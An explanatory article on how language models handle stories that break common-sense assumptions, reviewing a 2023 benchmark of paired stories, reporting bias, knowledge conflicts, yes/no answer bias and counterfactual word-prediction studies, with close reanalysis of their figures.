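# Language models and contexts that contradict common sense

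## What it means for a context to contradict a learned expectation

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text using a very large collection of it. Along with grammar and vocabulary, it learns regularities in what the text describes, such as that people like their soup hot, football matches have spectators, and hotels cost more than dormitories. A user can then give the model a text in which one of these regularities does not hold. *Can NLP Models Correctly Reason Over Contexts that Break the Common Assumptions?* (Varshney, Parmar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of such texts. In one, John likes tomato soup only when it is cold. He cooks a pot of it and leaves it uncovered for an hour, and the question is whether he will like it now.

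The answer is yes, though for most people it would be no, because soup that has stood for an hour has gone cold. A reader has to work out that the soup has cooled and then apply John's taste instead of the usual one. People do this easily, but the models of the time were worse at it. The largest version of Flan-T5, a Google model from 2022, scored nearly 19 percentage points lower on stories like this one than on matched stories about ordinary tastes.

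The story placed before the question is the *context*. The model's other source is whatever it learned in training.

### How a model comes to expect the usual

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the training procedure. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. A model makes better predictions if it gives "hot" a high probability in the places where people write "hot", so after billions of tokens the weights reflect what people tend to write about soup, without anyone entering a rule about it.

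A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it stored in its weights, or parameters, during training, as opposed to what it reads in the context. Its *prior* is what it expects before it reads the context, where "expects" means only that it gives one answer a higher probability than another. Researchers can measure the prior by asking the question without the context and recording the model's answer or its probabilities. This measurement is called the *no-context baseline*.

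Word prediction alone teaches a model a good deal about which events are usual. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022, later extended to newer models), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 that were trained only on word prediction. When one sentence in a pair was possible and the other was not ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), the models gave a higher probability to the possible one in 96% of pairs on average. When both were possible but one was unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"), they gave a higher probability to the likelier one in 78%. People scored 100% on the first kind of pair and 95% on the second. Cold soup, like a boy tutoring his nanny, is unlikely but possible. So these models had learned the kind of expectation at issue here, though less firmly than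 they had learned that laptops can't buy things.

Some of what looks like knowledge of events is also just association between words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one contained a word more closely associated with the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from either "the brake" or "the explorer". Only an explorer could in principle hand out a ticket, but "brake" is more closely associated with cars. Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of the pairs of this type.

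### Reporting bias

What a model has learned to expect may also differ from what is common in life, because people seldom write down the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme named this *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, and the counts would wrongly suggest that murder is more common than breathing and that people are usually late. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, while "was late" appeared some 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times.

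Gordon and Van Durme explain that writers leave out what their readers can supply for themselves, and write about what interests people. We say "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil". Text still contains indirect evidence of what is usual, though. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model trained on whole sentences can in principle learn from this evidence as well as from raw counts.

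How well a language model learns common sense that people rarely write down seems to depend on the model and on how one asks. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate reporting bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, can overcome some of it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, tested models on negative facts that people rarely state, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. Given two worked examples, a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) correctly answered "no" to 86% of questions about such false claims. When it had to write a true sentence from keywords such as "lion", "located at" and "ocean", it included the necessary negation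 only 49% of the time. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT, which scored 82% on the questions and 70% on the sentences. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) presents evidence that more data and bigger models alone do not give models trained on captioned images the kinds of reasoning that caption writers leave unstated.

A model's prior may differ from what a person considers normal. An experimenter who wants to know whether a story contradicts that prior has to measure the model's predictions without any context, because the experimenter's own expectations are only a guess at those predictions.

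### Two answers and the odds between them

The soup question has two candidate answers. "No" is the *prior-consistent answer*, the one that would be right in the usual case. "Yes" is the *context-consistent answer*, the one that follows from the story. Which of them a model gives depends on how strongly it favoured one beforehand and on how far the story moves it. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

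odds of an answer after reading = its odds without the context × strength of the context's evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that without the story a model favours "no" by 9 to 1, a probability of 90% if these are the only two answers. If the story favours "yes" with a strength of 5, the odds for "no" fall to 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8 to 1, and "no" is still the more likely answer at about 64%. If the strength is 30, the odds for "no" fall to 9 ÷ 30, or about 1 to 3.3, and "yes" becomes the more likely answer at about 77%. The switch comes at a strength of 9, where the story exactly cancels the prior.

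In the case with strength 5, a researcher who records only the model's top answer sees "no" both with and without the story, and may conclude that the model ignored the story. In fact the story lowered the probability of the usual answer by 26 percentage points, which wasn't enough to change the top answer.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the same relation in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into an addition. They point out that it is an exact identity for any two answers that have some probability both before and after the evidence arrives. This follows from the definition of strength as the factor by which the odds changed. The formula therefore describes only outputs, and it would fit a person's answers equally well. It does not imply that anything inside the network stores two numbers and multiplies them.

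It becomes a theory only when someone adds a claim about what the strength should be or actually is. The standard claim about what it should be is Bayes' rule, under which the strength equals the probability of the evidence if "yes" is right, divided by its probability if "no" is right. By that measure the soup story should be very strong, because once we know that John likes his soup only cold, almost the only way "no" could be right is if the soup is still warm after an hour. A model that draws a strength of only 5 from such a story has read it badly, whatever its prior was.

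Under Bayes' rule the prior also counts once. Kawada and Kellis tested this by raising the prior odds to a power, the prior weight, which equals 1 for a Bayesian reasoner. They gave models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer from a user or a calculator, which could be wrong, and compared the odds before and after. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models in this part of the study, so the models discounted their own earlier leanings. In the invented example, a weight of 0.4 would shrink prior odds of 9 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, and a push of strength 5 would then overturn them.

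That result is compatible with models sticking to the usual answer in the soup story. A model can copy a proposed sum, but it has to derive the answer "yes" in the story about John because the word never appears there. Even a model that gives its prior too little weight can get the story wrong if it extracts too little evidence from the text. Wrong answers alone therefore don't show whether a model gave its prior too much weight or extracted too little evidence.

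A model's reliance on a prior can also change as a text goes on. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) tracks a much cruder prior than common-sense expectations, which is how common each word is in general. Across 200 passages, models relied on it heavily at the start, then quickly less as coherent text accumulated, until the reliance levelled off, generally at a lower level in larger models. The decline depended on how much information the passage had supplied, not on its number of words.

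### Common assumptions and facts

"People like soup hot" is a *common assumption*, meaning that it usually holds but allows exceptions. Linguists and philosophers have long studied sentences of this form, called generics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "tigers are striped", which is true even though a few tigers have no stripes. Whether a generic is true also doesn't depend simply on whether it holds for most of the group. We accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, though only about one tick in a hundred does, and we reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are.

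Generalizations such as "birds fly" support conclusions that we may have to take back. In the textbook example, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so presumably Tweety flies. When we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we drop that conclusion but still hold that birds fly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) calls this default reasoning. In deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

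John's taste works the same way. The story contradicts the expectation a reader would otherwise have formed about John, but strictly speaking it doesn't contradict the assumption about soup, because one unusual person does not make that assumption false. The answer should therefore follow the story. It gives specific information about the person in question, there is no John outside the story to check it against, and accepting it requires no change of mind about people in general. However, the exception applies only to John. If the question were whether his dinner guests will enjoy the cold soup, the usual answer would be right again.

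Models do not always treat generics this way. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models and found that most either failed to distinguish default reasoning from deduction or read generics as statements about every case. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes a related failure. People still accept "birds fly" after being reminded that penguins do not, but every model in that study agreed with such generics significantly less after seeing an exception. A reader who takes "people like soup hot" to cover everybody must treat John as a counterexample and reject one of the two statements, while a reader who takes it as a generic can accept both.

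When a learned expectation concerns a fact, it and a context that contradicts it cannot both be right. Suppose a model has learned that Brazil has won the most football World Cups, and a document names Italy instead. It is not obvious that the model should follow the document. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, traces such conflicts to two main causes that call for opposite responses. If the world has changed since the model was trained, the document is probably right. If somebody has planted false information in the document, the model's memory is right. The survey argues against always preferring either source, and cites researchers who would have the model report both answers and let the user choose.

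Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, likewise treats the question of when context should override stored knowledge as open. She distinguishes between facts that never change, facts that change over time, and facts that are open to dispute. Her group found that altered documents swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which is the opposite of what one would hope.

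A test built on stories like John's has a right answer that hardly anyone would dispute, and a model that still answers hot soup for John is wrong. Researchers often build tests of contradicted facts by swapping one name for another in a genuine document. These tests require a decision about what the model ought to do, because a model that still answers Brazil may have helped its user.

### Three kinds of conflict

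Xu and colleagues call any such clash a *knowledge conflict*, and they distinguish three kinds according to where the clashing information comes from. The question about the World Cup can illustrate all of them:

- **Context against memory.** A user writes that Argentina has won the most titles, and the model has stored Brazil.
- **Context against context.** The model receives two documents, one of which names Germany and the other Brazil.
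- **Memory against memory.** The model names Brazil when the question comes in one wording and a different team when it comes in another, because its training texts disagreed.

The soup story belongs to the first kind, which is the subject here. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers have studied this kind more than the other two. In this narrower sense, a knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. Whether a text produces a conflict depends on the model as well as the text. A document that names Italy creates no such conflict for a model that has nothing stored about the World Cup, or that already had Italy stored. So Xu and colleagues advise researchers to select, for each model they test, the items that contradict its stored knowledge.

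## Paired stories that follow or break a common assumption

The soup story belongs to a set that Varshney and colleagues wrote to measure how much accuracy models lose when a story departs from the usual. For each common assumption, they wrote one story that follows it and one that breaks it. In the first soup story, John likes tomato soup only when it is hot; the second is the version with cold soup. The same yes/no question follows both stories, and the right answer is "no" after the first and "yes" after the second.

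These two stories differ by one word and require the same reasoning, so if a model gets the hot-soup story right and the cold-soup story wrong, the error can't be due to harder reasoning. However, a model can get the hot-soup story right without using John's stated taste, because assuming the usual taste gives the same answer. Only the cold-soup story, which breaks the assumption, shows whether the model used what it read. The *accuracy gap* is accuracy on stories that follow the assumption minus accuracy on stories that break it.

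Six computer science graduate students contributed to the set, which has 153 assumptions and 583 questions in five categories.

| Category | Assumptions | Questions | Example of an assumption | A story that breaks it, with its question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 33 | 131 | People prefer spacious homes with enough storage | John prefers small homes because he can manage them properly. His parents want to find him a bungalow. Will it please him? No |
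| Behaviors | 64 | 240 | People feel good when they meet an old friend | After a traumatic childhood, Kevin is uncomfortable around people he grew up with. Will he enjoy his school reunion? No |
| Objects | 17 | 73 | A branded watch costs more than a regular one | A luxury brand has launched a collection at low prices this month. Should Jimmy, who has a low budget, go for it? Yes |
| Events | 26 | 95 | Sporting events have an audience | This year's soccer final has no audience. Will supporters fill the stadium? No |
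| Others | 13 | 44 | Animals usually do not enter the gym | A New York gym has a high fee and so no restrictions on hours and entry. Will it let Jim bring his dog? Yes |

For each assumption, the researchers asked three people whether it was common, and in nearly all cases the majority agreed that it was. The questions were checked less independently, because the paper's authors wrote them and reviewed each other's work. They rejected items on which they agreed too little.

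The paper reports no baseline without context, so it does not show which assumptions each model had learned. An assumption that a model had not learned would not lower its score on the version that breaks it, so the measured gap between the two versions would be smaller.

For the human baseline, three people answered 20 items from each category in which the story follows the common assumption and 20 in which it breaks it. Their majority answer was correct on 99 of the 100 items that follow the assumption and 96 of the 100 that break it.

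### Accuracy on the two kinds of story

The models were four sizes of Flan-T5, the older question-answering model UnifiedQA from 2020, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from late 2022, which the paper calls GPT-3. The averages, in percent, were:

| | Following | Breaking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.00 | 96.00 | 3.0 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 89.19 | 70.67 | 18.5 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 87.83 | 68.61 | 19.2 |
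| Flan-T5-large | 84.73 | 63.47 | 21.3 |
| Flan-T5-base | 70.50 | 58.32 | 12.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 64.15 | 49.91 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 87.48 | 56.60 | 30.9 |

Varshney and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap is "as high as 20% absolute points", but they report a larger gap for Flan-T5-large and a much larger one for GPT-3, at almost 31 points. The figure of 20 seems to be rounded from the result for Flan-T5-xxl, which they single out in their introduction.

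GPT-3 was nearly as accurate as Flan-T5-xxl on ordinary stories but 14 points less accurate on unusual ones. Its score of 56.6% on the unusual stories was not much better than random guessing, which would get about half of the yes/no questions right. Good results on ordinary stories were therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle unusual ones.

The gap is also a poor measure when a model does badly on both kinds of story. Flan-T5-base had the smallest gap of any model here, but only because its accuracy was low even on stories that follow the assumption. Larger versions of Flan-T5 scored higher on both kinds, and the largest still had a gap of 18.5 points.

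The preferences category covers characters who, like John, dislike what most people like. GPT-3 scored 90.84% there when the character had the usual taste and 56.49% when he did not, a gap of 34 points. Flan-T5-xxl scored 88.17% and 68.7%, and people scored 95% on both. Preferences do not seem to have been especially difficult, though, because GPT-3's gap was about as large for behaviors (88.75% and 54.17%) and events (88.42% and 54.74%). The gap was smaller for objects (78.08% and 57.53%) and smallest for the mixed category (84.09% and 72.73%), which has so few questions that each is worth more than two points.

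### How often a model gets both versions right

The paper also reports *consistency*, the share of story pairs in which a model answers both versions correctly, because average accuracy does not show whether a model changed its answer when the story changed. A model's accuracy on each version limits the possible values of its consistency, as GPT-3's results on preferences illustrate.

Of the 131 questions in that category, GPT-3 answered 119 correctly after the following story (90.84%) and 74 after the breaking story (56.49%). It can't have got both versions right in more than 74 pairs, so its consistency is at most 56.49%. The lowest possible value arises when no pair contains two mistakes. GPT-3 made 12 mistakes on following stories and 57 on breaking ones, which can spoil at most 69 pairs. That leaves at least 62 pairs, or 47.33%, with both answers right. As a formula:

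lowest possible consistency = accuracy on following stories + accuracy on breaking stories − 100%

GPT-3's reported consistency is 49.62%, or 65 pairs, which is close to the bottom of this range. This is expected if the model often gives the same answer to both versions. When the right answers are opposite, as they are for the soup, repeating an answer gets one version right and the other wrong, so no pair contains two mistakes.

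Consistency near the bottom of the range is weak evidence by itself, because the range is so narrow. If GPT-3's mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, consistency would be about 51%, which is only two pairs more than the actual result. The breakdown of the 131 pairs is more informative. GPT-3 got both versions right in 65 pairs, only the version that follows the assumption in 54, only the version that breaks it in 9, and neither in 3. If the right answers are opposite in every pair, GPT-3 gave the same answer to both versions in 63 pairs, nearly half of them.

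By the same arithmetic, across all five categories, GPT-3 answered both stories correctly in 277 pairs, only the one that follows the assumption in 233, only the one that breaks it in 53, and neither in 20. So it gave the same answer to both stories in about half of the pairs.

These counts are approximate, because the paper's tables don't seem to use the same questions throughout. GPT-3's percentages all convert to whole numbers of questions, but some of the other models' figures could not have come from answers to the same pairs. Flan-T5-large's accuracies on preferences (87.03% and 66.03%) imply a consistency of at least 53%, but the reported value is 47.41%. Flan-T5-xxl's reported consistency of 56.3% is also slightly below its minimum.

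Across the categories, Flan-T5-xxl's reported consistency ranges from 50% to 68.42%, and UnifiedQA's from 15.91% to 28.89%.

### Stating the assumption, and asking in several ways

Varshney and colleagues also ran the test with the assumption stated alongside the story, so the input would include both that people generally like soup hot and that John likes it only cold. This experiment did not include GPT-3. The second and third columns below give average accuracies with the assumption stated. The last column comes from a separate measurement on stories that break the assumption, without the assumption stated.

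| | Following, assumption stated | Breaking, assumption stated | Assumptions with every variant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 92.11 | 68.10 | 33.99 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 90.22 | 62.44 | 31.70 |
| Flan-T5-large | 85.42 | 59.52 | 21.57 |
| Flan-T5-base | 71.36 | 53.00 | 15.36 |
| UnifiedQA | 65.01 | 44.77 | not reported |

With the extra sentence, all five models became less accurate on breaking stories and more accurate on following stories. The sentence should make no difference to the breaking stories, because "generally" allows for exceptions and John is one. Naming the rule might even have made it easier to notice that John departs from it. Flan-T5-xxl's accuracy on breaking stories fell only from 70.67% to 68.1%, or about 15 questions, and on behaviors it rose by a point. The six-point drop for Flan-T5-xl is more convincing, as is the consistent pattern across all five models.

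Varshney and colleagues attribute the fall to distraction by a sentence that the story contradicts. Their experiment can't show whether a model applied the general rule to John or the added words made the usual answer more probable.

The last column measures whether a model still answers correctly when a story is reworded. In one story, Matt always enjoys one-sided sports games. Tonight there is a close match and a one-sided one, and the model is asked whether he will watch the close match (no) and whether he will watch the one-sided match (yes). Another version describes the same taste in different words and asks again. A model gets credit for an assumption only if it answers every such variant correctly, which Flan-T5-xxl did for 52 of the 153 assumptions (33.99%).

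That is lower than 70.67% mostly because a model has to answer every question about an assumption correctly to get credit. There are nearly four questions per assumption on average, and a model with an independent 71% chance on each would get all four right only about a quarter of the time. Flan-T5-xxl did somewhat better than that, so its mistakes tended to cluster on particular assumptions. One advantage of this measure over plain accuracy is that a model that always answers "no" earns no credit for Matt, even though it gets half of his questions right.

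### Whether a leaning towards "no" could explain the gap

Varshney and colleagues found that in a large fraction of Flan-T5-xxl's mistakes, the model answered "no" when the right answer was "yes". In one example, Ronald never hires experienced people, Joan is inexperienced, and the question is whether he will consider her. The model's "no" could come from employers' usual preference for experience, or from *answer bias*, a tendency to give one of the two answers more often than the questions warrant.

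Such biases are common and can be large enough to hide what a model can do. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models and found a moderate bias towards "no" on yes/no questions. Some of the questions were about very short stories, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after she has travelled to the park. To correct the bias, they measured the average log-probability a model gave to each answer over 100 questions, half of them with the answer "yes", and subtracted it from that answer's score on the remaining questions. On the short stories, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to about 88%. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003 were also instruction-tuned, so their gains from the correction would probably be closer to the smaller one.

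Other work supports a leaning towards "no", within limits. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. Replacing a neutral choice such as "valid or void" with "is this clause valid?" made English answers that meant "void" 31% to 203% more frequent. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when he asked whether they disagreed that the clause was valid, even though "no" then meant that the clause was valid. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports a leaning towards "no" in judgments about stories. It appeared with plain questions for every combination of model and language, though its size varied.

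But models don't always lean in the same direction. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-003, the same model that did so badly on the breaking stories, whether sentences were grammatical. It answered "yes" 89.1% of the time, though only half of the sentences were grammatical. We therefore can't infer which way GPT-3 leaned on the stories about John and Matt from Flan-T5-xxl's mistakes or other models' tendencies.

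A leaning toward one answer produces an accuracy gap only if that answer is right more often for one type of story than for the other. Suppose the paired stories have opposite answers, and "yes" is right for 60% of the breaking stories and 40% of the following ones. A program that always prints "no" would then score 60% on following stories and 40% on breaking ones, a gap of 20 points, even though it has no common-sense expectations. If the right answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no" for each type, the same program would score 50% on both. The paper does not give the split.

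GPT-3's results put a rough limit on this explanation. It got just one version right in 286 pairs, the following version in 233 of them and the breaking version in 53. A leaning towards "no" could produce those numbers alone only if "yes" were the right answer after about four in five of the breaking stories in these pairs. If the share were 60%, as in the example, the leaning would give about 172 against 114, a gap of 10 points instead of 31. The set does not look as lopsided as four in five, since Matt's stories, for instance, come with one question of each kind. So answer bias may account for part of GPT-3's gap, but probably not most of it.

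A direct way to check whether a model simply favours one answer is to score questions separately by their right answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) did this for 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, using short inferences with words like "probably" and "might". They computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no", and reported the worse of the two. The smallest Qwen 3 model answered "yes" almost every time, so its worse score was 9.5%, even though its overall accuracy of 54.8% suggested weak but real ability. With reasoning mode switched off wherever possible, only 9 of the 29 models got above 50% on the worse score. Some models leaned towards "yes" and others towards "no".

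Another remedy is to ask each question in two opposite forms, as the logical reasoning test *LogicBench* (2024) does. For John, the second form would be "Will he dislike the soup now?". Suppose that without any story a model answers "no" to "Will he like it?" with a probability of 80%, and "yes" to "Will he dislike it?" with a probability of 50%. Both answers mean that he won't enjoy the soup, so the 30-point difference is due to the wording. Averaging the two gives the model's expectation about soup, here a 65% probability of dislike. The wording of the second form also matters. Hasan and colleagues found that the models averaged 52.3% on questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 33.6% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid".

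These precautions are still needed with better models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, and found some bias tied to the form of the answer in every configuration. In some, the bias was tied to the word "yes" or "no" or to the option printed first. In others it was tied to approval itself, whatever word expressed it, and also asking the question in its opposite form does not reveal that kind of bias. Huang also let the models answer in free text and had a separate model classify their decisions, which agreed well with the ratings the models gave on numerical scales. Researchers could score the soup story in the same way, by asking what John will think of his soup and then classifying the reply.

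Asking a model to work out the answer before it responds can also help. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged proposed answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.67% to 49% when the prompt used "Yes or No" instead of "True or False". With an instruction to solve the problem first, the same change in wording lowered accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

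### Doubtful items and a small set

Some of the questions allow either answer. The clearest case is the New York gym, where "no restrictions on the working hours and entry" most naturally means that members can come whenever they like. A person could reasonably doubt that it extends to dogs, but the official answer is "yes". In another story, John prefers small homes, and the official answer is that he won't like a bungalow, but in much of the English-speaking world a bungalow is a modest house on one floor. Flan-T5-xxl answered that he would like it, which Varshney and colleagues list as an error. Of the five errors they published, this is the only one in which the model answered "yes" and the official answer was "no". A leaning towards "no" therefore can't explain the model's answer, but that answer may not be wrong.

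The story about Matt has a milder form of the problem. Someone who always enjoys one-sided games may enjoy close ones too, so it does not strictly follow that Matt will skip the close match. The reworded version, in which he doesn't enjoy interesting games, removes the doubt.

The human results limit how much of the gap ambiguous stories can explain. If many breaking stories were ambiguous, people would often have disagreed with the official answers, but the majority answer differed from the official one on only 4 of 100. Even if the true rate for the whole set were twice that, it would account for a small part of Flan-T5-xxl's 18.5-point gap and a smaller part of GPT-3's 31-point gap.

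Some pairs are less closely matched than the soup stories. One version can say in a few words that Kevin likes old friends, but the version that breaks the assumption has to add a traumatic childhood to make his unease believable. Breaking stories may therefore be somewhat harder to read, whatever the reader's prior. People scored three points lower on them, which suggests that the extra difficulty is small for people, though it could be larger for a model.

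The set's small size casts more doubt on the details than on the main result. GPT-3's split of 54 pairs to 9 on preferences is far too uneven to be luck, but differences between categories or between neighbouring model sizes could be. Flan-T5-xl beat the larger Flan-T5-xxl on unusual preferences by 72.52% to 68.7%, a difference of five questions. The questions are also not independent, since the 131 on preferences come from only 33 assumptions, and a small group of people at one university chose them all.

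### Newer models

There appears to be no published rerun of this test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 31-point gap describes only a model from late 2022. The questions and answers have been public since 2023, so a rerun would have to account for the possibility that newer models may have seen them in training.

The most similar newer tests differ from the soup test. Kirkpatrick and Sterken included problems that state both a rule and its exception, such as that birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly. In the soup test, the assumption is unstated and the model has to work out the exception. Several of the leading models they tested in 2025 did well on their default-reasoning problems overall. But when asked for intermediate steps, the models that had scored above 75% without them lost an average of 11 points in accuracy.

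*BrainBench* (2026) has a category of puzzles that invite a default assumption. Models averaged 51.7% accuracy on it, with scores from 7% for GPT-4o Mini to 87% for a version of Claude Opus in reasoning mode. Because these are trick puzzles rather than paired stories, the scores don't measure how much accuracy a model loses when an ordinary story becomes an unusual one.

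## Whether models understand the situation or match words

A model can give the context-consistent answer without understanding the context. Suppose a text begins "If cats were vegetarians" and then says what families would feed them. "Cabbages" is the right continuation, but it also often appears near "vegetarians". A model that simply raises the probability of "cabbages" whenever "vegetarians" is nearby would look as if it had set aside what it learned about cats. This is a serious problem for tests that compare the probabilities of two words. The yes/no stories about John's soup carry less of this risk, because no word in them is especially associated with "yes" or "no".

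### The peanut in love

Researchers studying how people understand language faced the same question earlier. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum played short Dutch stories to listeners. In one, a woman sees a smiling, dancing peanut who sings about a girl he has just met, and the story continues with either "the peanut was in love" or "the peanut was salted". The researchers recorded the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word. The response is larger when the listener expects the word less. "Salted" would normally be much more likely than "in love", but after this story it produced the larger N400.

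One explanation is that listeners update their mental picture of the peanut and treat it as a living thing. Another is that words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" bring "in love" to mind, whoever the story is about. Van Berkum (2008) rejected the second explanation, arguing that associations between words can't account for such effects, which depend instead on how well a word fits the situation under discussion.

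Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, gave 60 of these stories to six Dutch language models. With only the last sentence as input, all six models gave the usual word a higher probability than the unusual one. With the whole story as input, none clearly favoured the usual word, and two versions of GPT-2 clearly favoured the unusual one.

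The researchers then repeated the test with word vectors, which are much cruder than a language model. Each vector is a list of numbers for one word, computed from which words tend to occur near it. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words before the final one and measured how close the average was to "salted" and to "in love". This method ignores word order and can't represent who did what to whom. Even so, with two of the three sets of vectors, the unusual word was closer after the full story. Success on the peanut story is therefore not evidence of anything beyond word association, although this result doesn't prove that people or language models work this way.

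Scrambling the context is one way to check whether a model is only matching words. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word. In one item, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___, where people expect "lipstick". The larger version of BERT ranked the expected word first in 35.3% of 34 such items. After Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, it still did so in 17.4%, so about half of its success did not depend on the order of those words.

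### The vegetarian cats

The example of the cats comes from an eye-tracking study by Ferguson and Sanford (2008), *Anomalies in real and counterfactual worlds*. People read about a world in which cats are vegetarians, then about families feeding their cats carrots or fish. They slowed briefly at a word that fitted the imagined world but not the real one. Even people who follow the text seem to keep their ordinary expectations at first.

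In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) turned these materials into a test for language models. They used 128 sentences from the original study and generated another 10,720 from templates. After each context, they compared the probabilities of two words, such as "cabbages" and "fish", and measured how often the word that fits the imagined world was more probable. The table gives this as a percentage for the generated sentences. The percentage should be high when "cabbages" is the right word and low when "fish" is.

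| Context | Right word | GPT-3 | MPNet | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fish | 14.7 | 36.6 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| "Because cats are carnivores ..." | fish | 2.5 | 15.6 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 14.3 |
| "If cats were vegetarians ..." | cabbages | 71.3 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 53.7 | 34.2 |
| "If cats were vegetarians ... In reality ..." | fish | 28.0 | 58.1 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

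All the models except GPT-3 were the smallest versions available, released between 2018 and 2020. The paper identifies GPT-3 as text-davinci-003 but dates the experiments to April to August 2022, before OpenAI released that model, so either the model name or the dates must be wrong.

Compared with the no-context baseline in the first row, the hypothetical sentence raised the share of items in which GPT-3 favoured "cabbages" by 57 points, to 71.3%. It raised RoBERTa's share by only 14 points, from 47.2% to 61.4%, so the third row alone understates how much more the sentence affected GPT-3. BERT's share hardly changed.

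The third row can't show whether a model followed the text, because the word "vegetarians" and the meaning of the sentence both favor "cabbages". The fourth row keeps the word "vegetarians", but "In reality" returns the text to the actual world, where cats eat fish. A model that matches words should still choose "cabbages", while one that uses the meaning of the text should switch to "fish". GPT-3 fell from 71.3% to 28%. RoBERTa fell only from 61.4% to 57.3%, and GPT-2 by less than two points, so most of the apparent overriding in the last two models was probably word association.

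GPT-3 showed it too. Its 28% is still about twice its no-context figure, although the wording of the final sentence differs slightly between the two conditions. It also did much worse on the hand-made sentences, where its preference for the imagined world fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% when the context returned to reality. The percentages for these sentences all correspond to whole numbers out of 32, so GPT-3 went from 22 items to 18, and RoBERTa from 17 to 12. With so few items, the comparison between the two models means little, but the hand-made set doesn't support the idea that GPT-3 reliably recognized the return to reality.

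The generated set is large, but its sentences are built from a limited number of templates, and some are odd, such as a published example that begins "If cats were greens". The hand-made sentences are more natural and rely less on obvious word pairs. In one, cats have developed language skills, and the choice is whether Judith would listen to her cat "talk" or "meow".

Li and colleagues also applied the consistency measure to word choices, counting how often a model chose correctly in both the imagined world and the real one. On the hand-made sentences, GPT-3 was correct in both for 50% of items, RoBERTa for 31.3%, MPNet for 28.1%, GPT-2 for 18.8% and BERT for 9.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

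### "If" and "because"

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether models are sensitive to what the grammar of a hypothetical implies. They replaced "cats" with "pets" so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about cats. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "fish" is the better word to follow "In fact, people feed the pets with". "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that they are, so "cabbages" is better. Since "vegetarians" appears in both versions, its association with "cabbages" can't explain a difference in the model's preferences between them.

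On the generated sentences, GPT-3 favoured "fish" in 47.6% of items after "if" and 32.2% after "because". RoBERTa did so in 35.7% and 31.3%, and BERT in 53% after either word. GPT-3 was therefore sensitive to the difference between the two words, but its rates differed by only about 15 points.

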